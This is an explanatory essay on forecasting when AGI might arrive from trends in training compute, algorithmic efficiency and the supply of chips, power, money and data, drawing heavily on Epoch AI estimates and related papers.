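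Sevilla and colleagues also proposed that a separate group of very large models appeared in late 2015, built by companies with much bigger budgets. These started 10 to 100 times above the existing trend and doubled about every ten months. This split could explain why earlier studies disagreed so much. Fitting one line through both groups shows very fast growth while the large models are appearing and a stall afterwards. But the large group had only 16 models, which the researchers first picked out by intuition, and they said they were not confident in the distinction.

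| Study | Models covered | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 well-known systems | 2012–2018 | 11.5-fold | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 19 milestone systems | 1952–2010 | 1.5-fold | 21 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 72 regular-scale systems | 2010–2022 | 4.3-fold | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large-scale systems | 2015–2022 | 2.3-fold | 9.9 months |
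| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1-fold | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest at each date | 2018–2024 | 4.2-fold | 5.8 months |
| Our World in Data, 2026 | Notable models | 2010–2026 | 4.3-fold | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Frontier language models | 2020–2026 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |

The estimates have settled at between four- and fivefold a year as the data have grown. A forecast of when somebody will first reach a given amount of compute needs the trend for frontier models, which are the largest, rather than the trend for notable models. A model can count as notable because researchers cite it heavily, because it set a benchmark record or because many people use it, so that group includes many small models.

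### How to look for a bend

On a logarithmic scale, steady growth appears as a straight line and a slowdown as a bend. Two lines joined at a bend always fit the data at least as well as one line, so the improvement has to be large enough to justify the extra complexity. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI compared the two fits using a score that penalizes each added parameter, and repeated the comparison on 1,000 random resamples of the data. The bend did not improve the fit enough to justify including it for notable models as a whole, but the fit with a bend scored better in every resample for models that were among the ten largest when they came out. The compute used to train those models had grown more slowly since about 2018, at 4.2-fold a year.

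That result depended on leaving out AlphaGo Zero and its close relative AlphaGo Master, which Epoch AI excluded because most of their training compute went into simulating games. Including them, at the compute estimates of the time, reduced the growth after 2018 to 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI suggested that developers before 2018 had been catching up with hardware that was already available, while runs above about 10^22 FLOP needed large purpose-built clusters, but it was not confident in this explanation.

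The training compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from 2017 to 2024, largely because they started small. The biggest language models caught up with the largest AI models of any kind around the release of GPT-3 in mid-2020, and their growth then slowed to about fivefold a year. A forecaster who extended the 9.5-fold trend would have mistaken this catch-up period for a lasting rate of growth.

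Epoch AI then tested its growth rates on models already released. Starting from GPT-3, fourfold growth a year implied that the largest training run would use 1 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and fivefold growth implied 3 × 10^25. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 was 2 × 10^25. The test was somewhat generous, because Epoch AI already knew the outcome. Data from before GPT-3 would have suggested anywhere from threefold to sevenfold growth.

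The same test applies to later models. For July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, growth of four- to fivefold a year from GPT-3 implies a training run of between 3.7 × 10^26 and 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26, which is within that range. By September 2026 the range is 1.8 × 10^27 to 7.5 × 10^27, and Astra's 9.4 × 10^26 is about half the lower end. The largest known run grew by a factor of 1.9 in those 14 months, while fivefold annual growth would have multiplied it by 6.4.

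| Largest known run at release | Date | Estimated FLOP | Growth per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | September 2016 | 6.6 × 10^21 | |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 2.9-fold |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4.5-fold |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 4.3-fold |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 2.5-fold |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10^26 | 1.7-fold |

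Two recent models are little evidence for a new trend, especially as the record also grew slowly between 2016 and 2020 and then sped up again. Astra's figure is also uncertain. Axios reports that OpenAI trained it at a Stargate site in Texas. The only Stargate site in Texas with many chips at the time was in Abilene, which by Epoch AI's estimates had the computing power of about 250,000 H100s from December 2025 until May 2026. An H100 does about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so at a third of peak speed the site would have needed about 130 days to perform 9.4 × 10^26 operations. That is plausible, but 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast, and a run of the same length that used it throughout would have performed nearly 2 × 10^27. If the true figure were three times as high, Astra would be on the 4.3-fold trend from Grok 4.

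### Missing data

About half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading models. These gaps can make the record for the largest training run too low, but not too high, because a company may have completed a larger run than Astra without disclosing it. Developers used to disclose more, so the gaps are concentrated at the recent end of the graph, where missing large runs would look like a slowdown.

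Anthropic is a likely source of any record training run missing from the database. The seven largest known runs all belong to OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Yet according to Epoch AI, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its index of general capabilities in November 2026, compared with 169 for OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic may have used more compute than OpenAI did, or it may have had better methods and used less. Outsiders can't tell which from the score. The database has the same problem, because Epoch AI looked for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by searching for those that scored at least as well as models known to exceed that amount. As methods improve, a high score becomes weaker evidence of a large run.

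### Computation that went elsewhere

Developers may also have had enough chips for larger runs but used them for something else. Training a language model has two main stages: pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and post-training, in which the developer refines it, increasingly by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning).

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes how new methods of reinforcement learning changed the economics of training. Until about September 2024, developers of most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. These methods then let developers cut pre-training compute about tenfold and still get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer spending $2 million on post-training could reduce its pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million.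 OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and did not have time to work out the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5, so it applied them to a smaller one and released that as GPT-5.

Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1 percent of the total would catch up with pre-training in eight months, and further growth would then require a larger total. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, and Astra did use about 4.5 times as much. But the two models were 18 months apart, so OpenAI's largest run grew only 2.7-fold a year.

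The final training run uses less than half of a developer's compute. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of this went to research and experiments, and estimates that serving users took up about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, a larger share than the year before. Epoch AI's Josh You, quoted in Transformer, estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP in early 2025 would have tied up around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months. Josh You called that "pretty irresponsible" and did not expect a new pre-training run of that size until 2027.

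OpenAI's priorities have since changed, and it probably used a smaller share of its computing power to train Astra than to train GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that the company's fleet was equivalent to 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Running at a third of peak speed, the whole 2024 fleet could have trained GPT-4.5 in 19 days, and the whole 2025 fleet could have trained Astra in the same time. But GPT-4.5 came out two months after the end of 2024, while Astra came out eight months after the end of 2025. If the fleet kept quadrupling each year, it doubled in the extra six months, and Astra took about half as large a share of OpenAI's computing power as GPT-4.5 had. With the same share as GPT-4.5, Astra would have used about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP, in line with fourfold annual growth in training compute since GPT-3.

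What counts as training compute is becoming less clear. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute for a larger model that wrote some of its training data. OpenAI said that other models had a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for the company. If the estimate of 9.4 × 10^26 doesn't include the compute those models used, it leaves out part of the compute needed to produce Astra.

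The evidence points to a real slowdown in the growth of the largest known training run since early 2025, but a shift in how developers use their chips could explain most of it, and missing data may exaggerate it. The slowdown could also reverse quickly. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for OpenAI's next models. If OpenAI used all of them for one run as long as Astra's and released the result by September 2027, the largest known run would have grown about fourfold in a year.

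If AGI needs a certain amount of compute in a single training run, moving chips from training to experiments or to serving customers delays it. But some of the compute spent on experiments may bring AGI closer if it leads to better methods, even though it doesn't appear in the record of training runs.

### What the supply figures count

Because companies disclose so little about individual runs, forecasters can also estimate the supply of computing power from sales reports, financial filings and satellite images. Epoch AI usually states this supply in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same nominal speed.

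The computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which excludes chips sold earlier, has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is down from about sixfold in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush to buy H100s. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. Epoch AI notes that they may only reflect a pause between chip generations, since Nvidia's latest sales figures did not yet include its new Rubin chips.

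Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. Because installation takes time, about 16 million were running if the delay was one quarter, or about 12 million if it was two. These totals include chips that recommend videos or generate images. OpenAI probably used 10 to 15 percent of the chips in operation, and the five best-equipped developers together used less than half.

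The size of the largest data center indicates how big a run could be without connecting several sites. Since August 2024 the record has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The largest site had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 (Colossus 1, xAI's site in Memphis) and 1.5 million by November 2026 (its neighbor, Colossus 2). At a third of peak speed, Colossus 2 could perform about 4.3 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, more than four times Astra's total. So by late 2026 a single site was large enough for a run on the old trend. Runs can exceed what one site allows, since developers have already trained models such as GPT-4.5 across several clusters. A large site also doesn't imply a large run, because the owner may divide it among many customers and tasks.

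Developers' spending on compute is the measure closest to the decision a forecaster wants to predict. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Computing power should grow faster than spending, because each dollar buys more of it as chips improve. In both 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's electrical capacity tripled while its computing power roughly quadrupled. However, higher rental prices can reduce how much computing power a dollar buys, and those prices rose by about 30 percent in early 2026. Spending also covers all uses of a developer's chips, including serving customers.

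| Measure | What it counts | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold per quarter | New computing power worldwide, for all AI uses | 2.5-fold |
| Installed total | All AI chips sold so far | 3-fold in 2025 |
| Largest data center | Computing power at one site | 3.3-fold |
| OpenAI's fleet | One developer's chips, for all purposes | about 4-fold in 2024 and 2025 |
| Compute spending | Dollars, for all purposes | 4-fold (Anthropic), 3-fold (OpenAI) |

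All of these rates are below the fivefold yearly growth of frontier training runs since 2020. Training runs can outgrow the world's supply of chips for a while, as developers take a larger share of the chips and put more of them into one run for longer. Each of these increases has a limit, so eventually the largest run can't grow faster than the chip supply, which will grow about 2.5-fold a year unless chip sales speed up. Starting from 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026, the largest run would reach 10^30 FLOP in 2031 with fivefold yearly growth and in 2034 with 2.5-fold growth. At the 1.7-fold rate between Grok 4 and Astra, it would reach 10^30 FLOP in 2039.

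## Counting better algorithms as extra compute

Those dates assume that an operation spent on training in 2034 will achieve no more than one spent today. In the past later operations have achieved much more, because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computation. Forecasters allow for this by treating the saving as extra compute. They fix a level of performance, work out how many times less compute a newer method needs to reach it, and multiply the actual compute by that factor. The product is effective compute:

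effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a base year

Suppose a model took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2024 and the methods of 2026 can match it with 10^24. The gain is tenfold, so a run of 10^27 FLOP in 2026 counts as 10^28 in 2024 terms. It should perform about as well as a run of 10^28 FLOP would have with the methods of 2024.

The two factors multiply, so their growth rates do too. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold, which is 1.08 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.60. Closing the gap between 10^27 and 10^30 FLOP then takes 2.8 years instead of 5. Counting from the end of 2026, the date moves from 2031 to 2029.

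### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much better algorithms had reduced the compute needed for image recognition. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 classifier whose top five guesses included the right label for 79.1 percent of a standard set of photographs. For most of the later classifiers, they trained open-source versions from scratch and noted when each one reached this accuracy.

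By 2019 the best classifier, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to train to the same accuracy. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as much computation. The compute required had halved every 16 months, while Moore's Law would have given only an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

The 44-fold figure depends on some fairly arbitrary choices. AlexNet came within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if training had ended there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how fast a model adjusts its parameters, which often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four.

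The rate also varied between fields. In translation, the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, needed 61 times less compute to match a system from three years earlier, a halving every six months. Within image recognition, a more demanding accuracy target gave a halving time of 17 months, almost the same as for AlexNet's accuracy. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) later used a statistical method to estimate a halving time of nine months for image recognition, with a 95 percent interval from under 4 months to 25 months.

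Hernandez and Brown estimated the growth in effective compute by multiplying a 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018 by OpenAI's figure of 300,000-fold growth in training compute, which gives a 7.5-million-fold increase. With Epoch AI's later figure of about 14,000-fold for that growth, the result falls to about 350,000-fold. Because the estimate is a product, errors in the two factors also multiply.

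This way of measuring also leaves out the progress that first made the target reachable, because it starts only when somebody reaches the target. The omission matters for AGI, and Hernandez and Brown suggest that the earlier progress could amount to another factor of 100 or more.

### Language models

Retraining a decade of language models would be expensive, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the compute saved by better algorithms statistically. They recorded the number of parameters N, the amount of training data D and the error at predicting standard texts for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a known scaling law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, in which the error L falls as N and D grow. They then let each parameter and each piece of data count for more every year, at constant growth rates, and found the rates that best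 fit the models' errors. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so adding the growth rates of "effective" parameters and "effective" data gives the growth rate of effective compute.

The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency per year, with an interval of 1.8- to 5.3-fold.

Models grew much larger over the same years, which makes it hard to tell which improvement came from size and which from methods. Ho and colleagues attributed 60 to 95 percent of the performance gains to larger models and more data, and the rest to algorithms. They also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, which is plainly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that estimated algorithmic progress might be as much as nine times slower without this assumption. Anson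 Ho, who led the study with Tamay Besiroglu, calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). He now gives a 95 percent interval of 1.5- to 64-fold a year for algorithmic progress.

A simpler measurement comes out close to the original estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

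Predicting text is not the same as doing useful work, however. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore used test results. They put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of ability and assumed that

ability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b reflects the quality of a model's methods and data. To find k, they compared larger and smaller models from the same family, which share a training recipe. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta's Llama series, and k averaged 0.168 (using natural logarithms). Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. More compute could have produced the same rise in ability, and the amount needed is a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

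The result is very sensitive to k. The first Llama family implies a fivefold yearly gain, the second fourfold, and the third 20-fold. Extra compute improved the models less in the third family, so algorithms account for more of the overall progress in the calculation. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1- to 50-fold.

Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, reports even higher figures but measures something different, which is how fast the smallest training run to have reached a given test score shrank between 2023 and 2025. Across a series of scores, the median fall was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was 57-fold. Results for single scores ran from twofold to about 30,000-fold, which shows how little data lay behind some of them. Scher expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200.

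Scher explains that this is the rate of catching up, or how quickly other developers can reproduce an ability that somebody has already demonstrated. Those developers know the ability is possible, and they can train on text from the leading model. A developer trying to build the first AGI has neither advantage. Catch-up rates are therefore useful for forecasting how fast AGI would spread, but they would make forecasts of its arrival too early.

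### Savings that grow with the size of the run

A single multiplier makes sense only if a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by replacing the newer components of a small modern Transformer with older ones and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most components had saved less than a factor of two. They also compared the Transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before it. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTM to Transformer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Ho and Besiroglu's team had extrapolated a 22,000-fold gain for roughly the same decade.

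The difference comes mostly from methods that save more as training runs get larger. In an example with invented exponents, the removable part of the error falls with compute C as 1/C^0.08 under an old method and as 1/C^0.10 under a new one. The old method then needs compute proportional to C^(0.10/0.08), or C^1.25, to match a run of C operations with the new one. The saving therefore grows as C^0.25, becoming ten times larger whenever compute grows 10,000-fold. If compute grows fourfold a year, the measured saving rises 1.4-fold a year, even if nobody invents another method.

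In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the researchers set a stricter target. They extended the curves to the training runs of 2023 and estimated that all the improvements together reduced the compute needed about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of this reduction came from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of its training data.

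Anson Ho points out that the experiments stopped at around 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for the LSTMs, whereas the 2023 estimate is for runs of about 10^22. The exact numbers are less certain than the idea of scale-dependence because they rely on this long extrapolation.

If the idea is right, the rate of progress depends on the method used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger Transformers of a modern type. The series gains 63 percent in efficiency each year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes how this can mislead, since a single improvement whose benefit grows with compute looks like a steady stream of new ones.

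Forecasts that look forward from today can count the same algorithmic progress twice. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI would take 10^30 FLOP with present methods. That figure already includes whatever advantage Transformers have at 10^30 FLOP, so the forecaster should not also multiply future compute by the historical growth of that advantage. Only methods that improve on today's should bring the date forward.

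But scale can't explain all of the progress in AI models. The largest known training run only about doubled between July 2025 and September 2026, and models still improved considerably. Better data and new kinds of training are more likely reasons for that improvement.

### Better data and longer reasoning

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effects of data and model design. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained many combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. Switching from 2019 data to 2025 data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and making the same change in recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. The overall gain was 1.57-fold a year.

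This estimate is much lower than the others for good reasons. Patel and Han's training runs were tiny by current standards, and they think many advances in model design helped mainly by making very large runs possible, for instance by keeping them stable, rather than by saving computation. The benefit of careful data selection, by contrast, may shrink in large models, which have plenty of capacity for mediocre text.

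It is also unclear how far gains from data carry over to AGI. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions meant to raise its test scores, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages. Millidge accepts this because the things Llama 2 is probably better at, such as recalling old forum posts, hardly matter. Still, part of the measured gain comes from training for the tests. A forecaster who doubts that the tests cover what AGI needs should use a lower rate of algorithmic progress.

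Some savings also leave out compute that somebody else has used. Developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the abilities of BERT, a larger model, and took only 3 percent as much compute to train, but it could not have existed without BERT. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability, but it gives no comparable saving to a developer who needs an ability that no model yet has.

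Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are even harder to represent with a single multiplier. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to such models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. But these models need more computation for every answer, so part of the computation moves from training to use. The tenfold gain was also a single step, so it shouldn't be extended into the 2030s as a yearly rate.

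Anson Ho's best guess for all of this together, including post-training, is a tenfold gain in efficiency each year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50 times. Ho finds it hard to explain a tenfold gain by algorithms alone. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, came out almost six years after GPT-2. At tenfold a year, its methods would be nearly a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, yet the two models have fairly similar designs.

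### Algorithms need experiments

Multiplying the two growth rates treats them as independent, but they probably aren't, because researchers need computing power to find out which ideas work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments and other preliminary work took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Small trials are not always enough. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

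Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily researchers' work can replace compute in leading AI companies. In their basic model, it can replace compute quite easily. In a second version, which accounts for experiments near the frontier getting bigger as the frontier moves, extra researchers achieve little without extra compute. Whitfill and Wu had too little data to settle which version is right. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute behind published innovations directly, but could count only the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The amount of compute used for failed attempts and earlier work is unknown.

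A worked example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that growth in training compute slows from fourfold a year to the pace of Moore's Law, a quarter of its former speed on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms go on improving threefold a year regardless, effective compute still grows 4.2-fold, and a gap of three orders of magnitude closes in 4.8 years. If algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion, to 1.32-fold a year, effective compute grows only 1.9-fold and the wait is 11 years. (AI systems that take over the research could weaken this link, if they find better methods with the same compute.)

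### Choosing a rate

| Source | What stays fixed | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Error at predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Error at predicting text, extrapolated to large runs | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Cunningham and colleagues | GPT-2's error at predicting text | 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold |
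| Patel and Han | Scores on easy tests, small runs | 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined score on 38 tests | up to 2025 | 6-fold |
| Scher | Combined test score, catching up | 2023–2025 | 16- or 57-fold |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's guess) | General ability, all stages of training | recent years | 10-fold |

Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ by an order of magnitude, more than estimates of any other input to its model of AI progress. Published forecasts still tend to use values from the middle of the range. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a doubling every 4.5 months, or 6.3-fold a year. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). The *International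 AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold, along with fivefold growth in training compute, which together make 10- to 30-fold growth in effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses tenfold for hardware, spending and algorithms combined and calls this conservative.

A reasonable central estimate for forecasting the first AGI is that better algorithms multiply effective compute by three each year, with a range of about 1.5 to 10. Measurements based on predicting text give two- to threefold. Those based on tests are higher, partly because they include real progress in post-training and partly because they include tuning for the tests and the one-time step to reasoning models. Forecasters have reason to go above three if they expect more such steps, or below it if they give more weight to scale-dependence.

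How much the choice matters depends on what training compute does. For the gap from 10^27 to 10^30 FLOP, the waits are:

| Algorithmic gain per year | Compute grows fourfold a year | Compute grows at the pace of Moore's Law |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3.9 years | 9.2 years |
| 3-fold | 2.8 years | 4.8 years |
| 10-fold | 1.9 years | 2.6 years |

If compute keeps growing quickly, the forecast date varies by only two years across the whole range of rates of algorithmic progress. If compute growth slows, the date varies by more than six years, and the fast rates become less believable because researchers would have less computing power for experiments. The spread is larger in both cases for a more distant target. According to the blogger Scott Alexander, the researcher Ajeya Cotra's well-known forecast of about 2050 may be more than a decade too late because it assumed too low a rate of algorithmic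 progress.

Combining these figures can easily count the same gain twice. The target and the multiplier need the same base year, so if the target assumes the methods of 2026, only improvements after 2026 count. Multiplying the gains from separate innovations also overstates the total. The savings that Gundlach and colleagues measured one at a time multiply to 21.7-fold, but the combined saving was 7.9-fold. In Patel and Han's experiment, gains of 12-fold from data and 3.7-fold from recipes would multiply to 44-fold, but the joint rate of 1.57-fold a year gives only 15-fold over six years.

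Some software improvements count as part of training compute instead. FlashAttention speeds up training by moving data around a chip more efficiently, without changing the number of operations. The chips run closer to their peak speed, so the benefit already shows up in training compute. A forecast that extrapolates test scores directly should leave out the multiplier, because better algorithms have already helped raise the scores.

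The growth rates for compute and algorithms should also come from the same years. Training compute grew about fivefold a year while developers were mainly enlarging their pre-training runs. The highest estimates of algorithmic progress include the later move to reasoning models, which let OpenAI train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Multiplying fivefold compute growth by a tenfold algorithmic gain would give 50-fold growth a year, but there is little evidence that developers have sustained both rates at once.

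## Testing whether the growth can continue

Multiplying growth rates gives a sensible date only if the growth continues until then. To test this, a forecaster extends the compute trend to a target year and estimates the chips, electricity, money and training data that a training run of that size would need. The forecaster then compares each amount with what could be available by that year. Whichever input runs short first limits the size of the run.

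### A run 100 times larger than today's largest

The largest known training run, which produced GPT-6 Astra, used about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so a run 100 times larger would use 9.4 × 10^28. At fourfold growth a year from September 2026, somebody would complete it around the start of 2030. The conversion needs several assumptions:

- The run lasts 180 days, or 1.56 × 10^7 seconds.
- It uses 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 has a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, and the chips achieve a third of their peak.
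- An H100 needs 1,700 watts, including cooling and networking, and the chips of 2029 do four times as much per watt.
- The developer buys the chips at the end of 2028, price-performance improves 49 percent a year until then, and the rest of the data center costs as much as the chips.
- The model learns from 20 tokens of text per parameter, roughly the ratio that Hoffmann's 2022 study of scaling laws recommended.

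One H100 would perform about 1.04 × 10^22 operations in 180 days, so the run needs about 9 million H100-equivalents. At 425 watts each, they would draw just under 4 gigawatts. In late 2025 the average buyer paid about $11,400 for the computing power of one H100. If that price falls to about $3,450 by the end of 2028, as projected, the chips would cost $31 billion and the whole system about $60 billion. If prices stayed at their late-2025 level, the system would cost about $210 billion. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives a model with 28 trillion parameters trained on 560 trillion tokens of text.

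| Resource | Needed | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 9 million H100-equivalents | 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025 |
| Electricity | 4 GW | about 1 GW at the largest site in September 2026 |
| Money | $60–210 billion | $220 billion of capital spending by Amazon in 2026 |
| Text | 560 trillion tokens | 36–40 trillion in large disclosed datasets of 2025 |

### Electric power

The assumptions about power come from Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 study that projected electricity would be the first limit developers met. Four gigawatts is a small fraction of the 1,200 GW of generating capacity in the United States, but it is a lot to deliver to one place, since even an aluminum smelter draws only about 1 GW.

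Data centers are approaching this scale quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the largest site, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of computing equipment. If the record keeps doubling at that pace, it will pass 4 GW in 2028.

A developer can also spread a training run over several sites. The 2024 study estimated that the best-equipped American company could gather 2 to 45 GW of power this way by 2030. In later work, Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI expected the largest runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 GW.

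Developers can avoid a power shortage if they plan ahead and pay for new supply. The 2024 study projected that by 2030 the equipment to power a training run would cost about 40 percent as much as the GPUs, and that new gas or solar plants would take three to five years from the decision to build. Power for a run in 2030 therefore depends largely on decisions that companies have already made or will make soon.

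### Chips and memory

Nine million H100-equivalents is a modest share of the likely supply. Companies bought about 13 million in 2025. If sales stayed at that level, total purchases would reach about 60 million by the end of 2028, and the run would need 15 percent of them. OpenAI probably has nearly that share already. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the total would be about 340 million, and the run would need less than 3 percent. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026.

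Continuing to grow after that will be difficult. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, assumed that the leading developers would do so by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Its *Compute Forecast* projected that the leading company's compute would grow 40-fold by December 2027, with only about tenfold coming from growth in the world's stock of chips. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together already used 20 to 30 percent of global AI compute in 2025. Even if they took every AI chip in the world, their compute would grow only three- to fivefold.

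Growth then depends on how quickly factories can make AI chips. Besides a processor, an AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two. In 2024 Epoch AI considered memory and packaging the tightest constraints on production. By 2026 memory was scarce throughout the industry. Android Authority reported in December, citing the market researcher IDC, that supply agreements and AI orders took about half of the available memory capacity, and that the average smartphone would cost about 29 percent more in 2026. If AI companies outbid phone makers for all the remaining memory, their supply would double, but further growth would require new factories.

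*3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, ranks the constraints in the opposite order from Epoch AI. Patel expects memory and processor manufacturing to limit AI by 2030 and thinks the United States can add 20 GW of power a year without much trouble. Events in 2026 fit his view better, since the memory shortage has already raised prices across the electronics industry while the power record has kept rising.

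Larger projects also take longer to build. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), which Anson Ho co-wrote, calls this an underappreciated reason to expect slower growth. A company can rent a few thousand GPUs immediately, but it has to commit to a multi-gigawatt site years before it knows whether the previous model will earn enough to justify building the site.

### Money

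By mid-2026, the largest cloud companies were close to spending more on capital projects than their operations brought in. In June, Epoch AI compared the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash their business brings in before investment. Since early 2023, capital spending had grown about 70 percent a year and cash flow about 23 percent. Extending these trends, Epoch AI expected spending to exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

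*Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In From Operations* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the five companies spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and brought in $542.9 billion from operations. Their spending had never exceeded their operating cash flow in data going back to 2011. The companies remain profitable because accountants spread the cost of a data center over its useful life, but they now have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to build more. Alphabet raised about $29 billion from debt and $12 billion from share sales in its third quarter.

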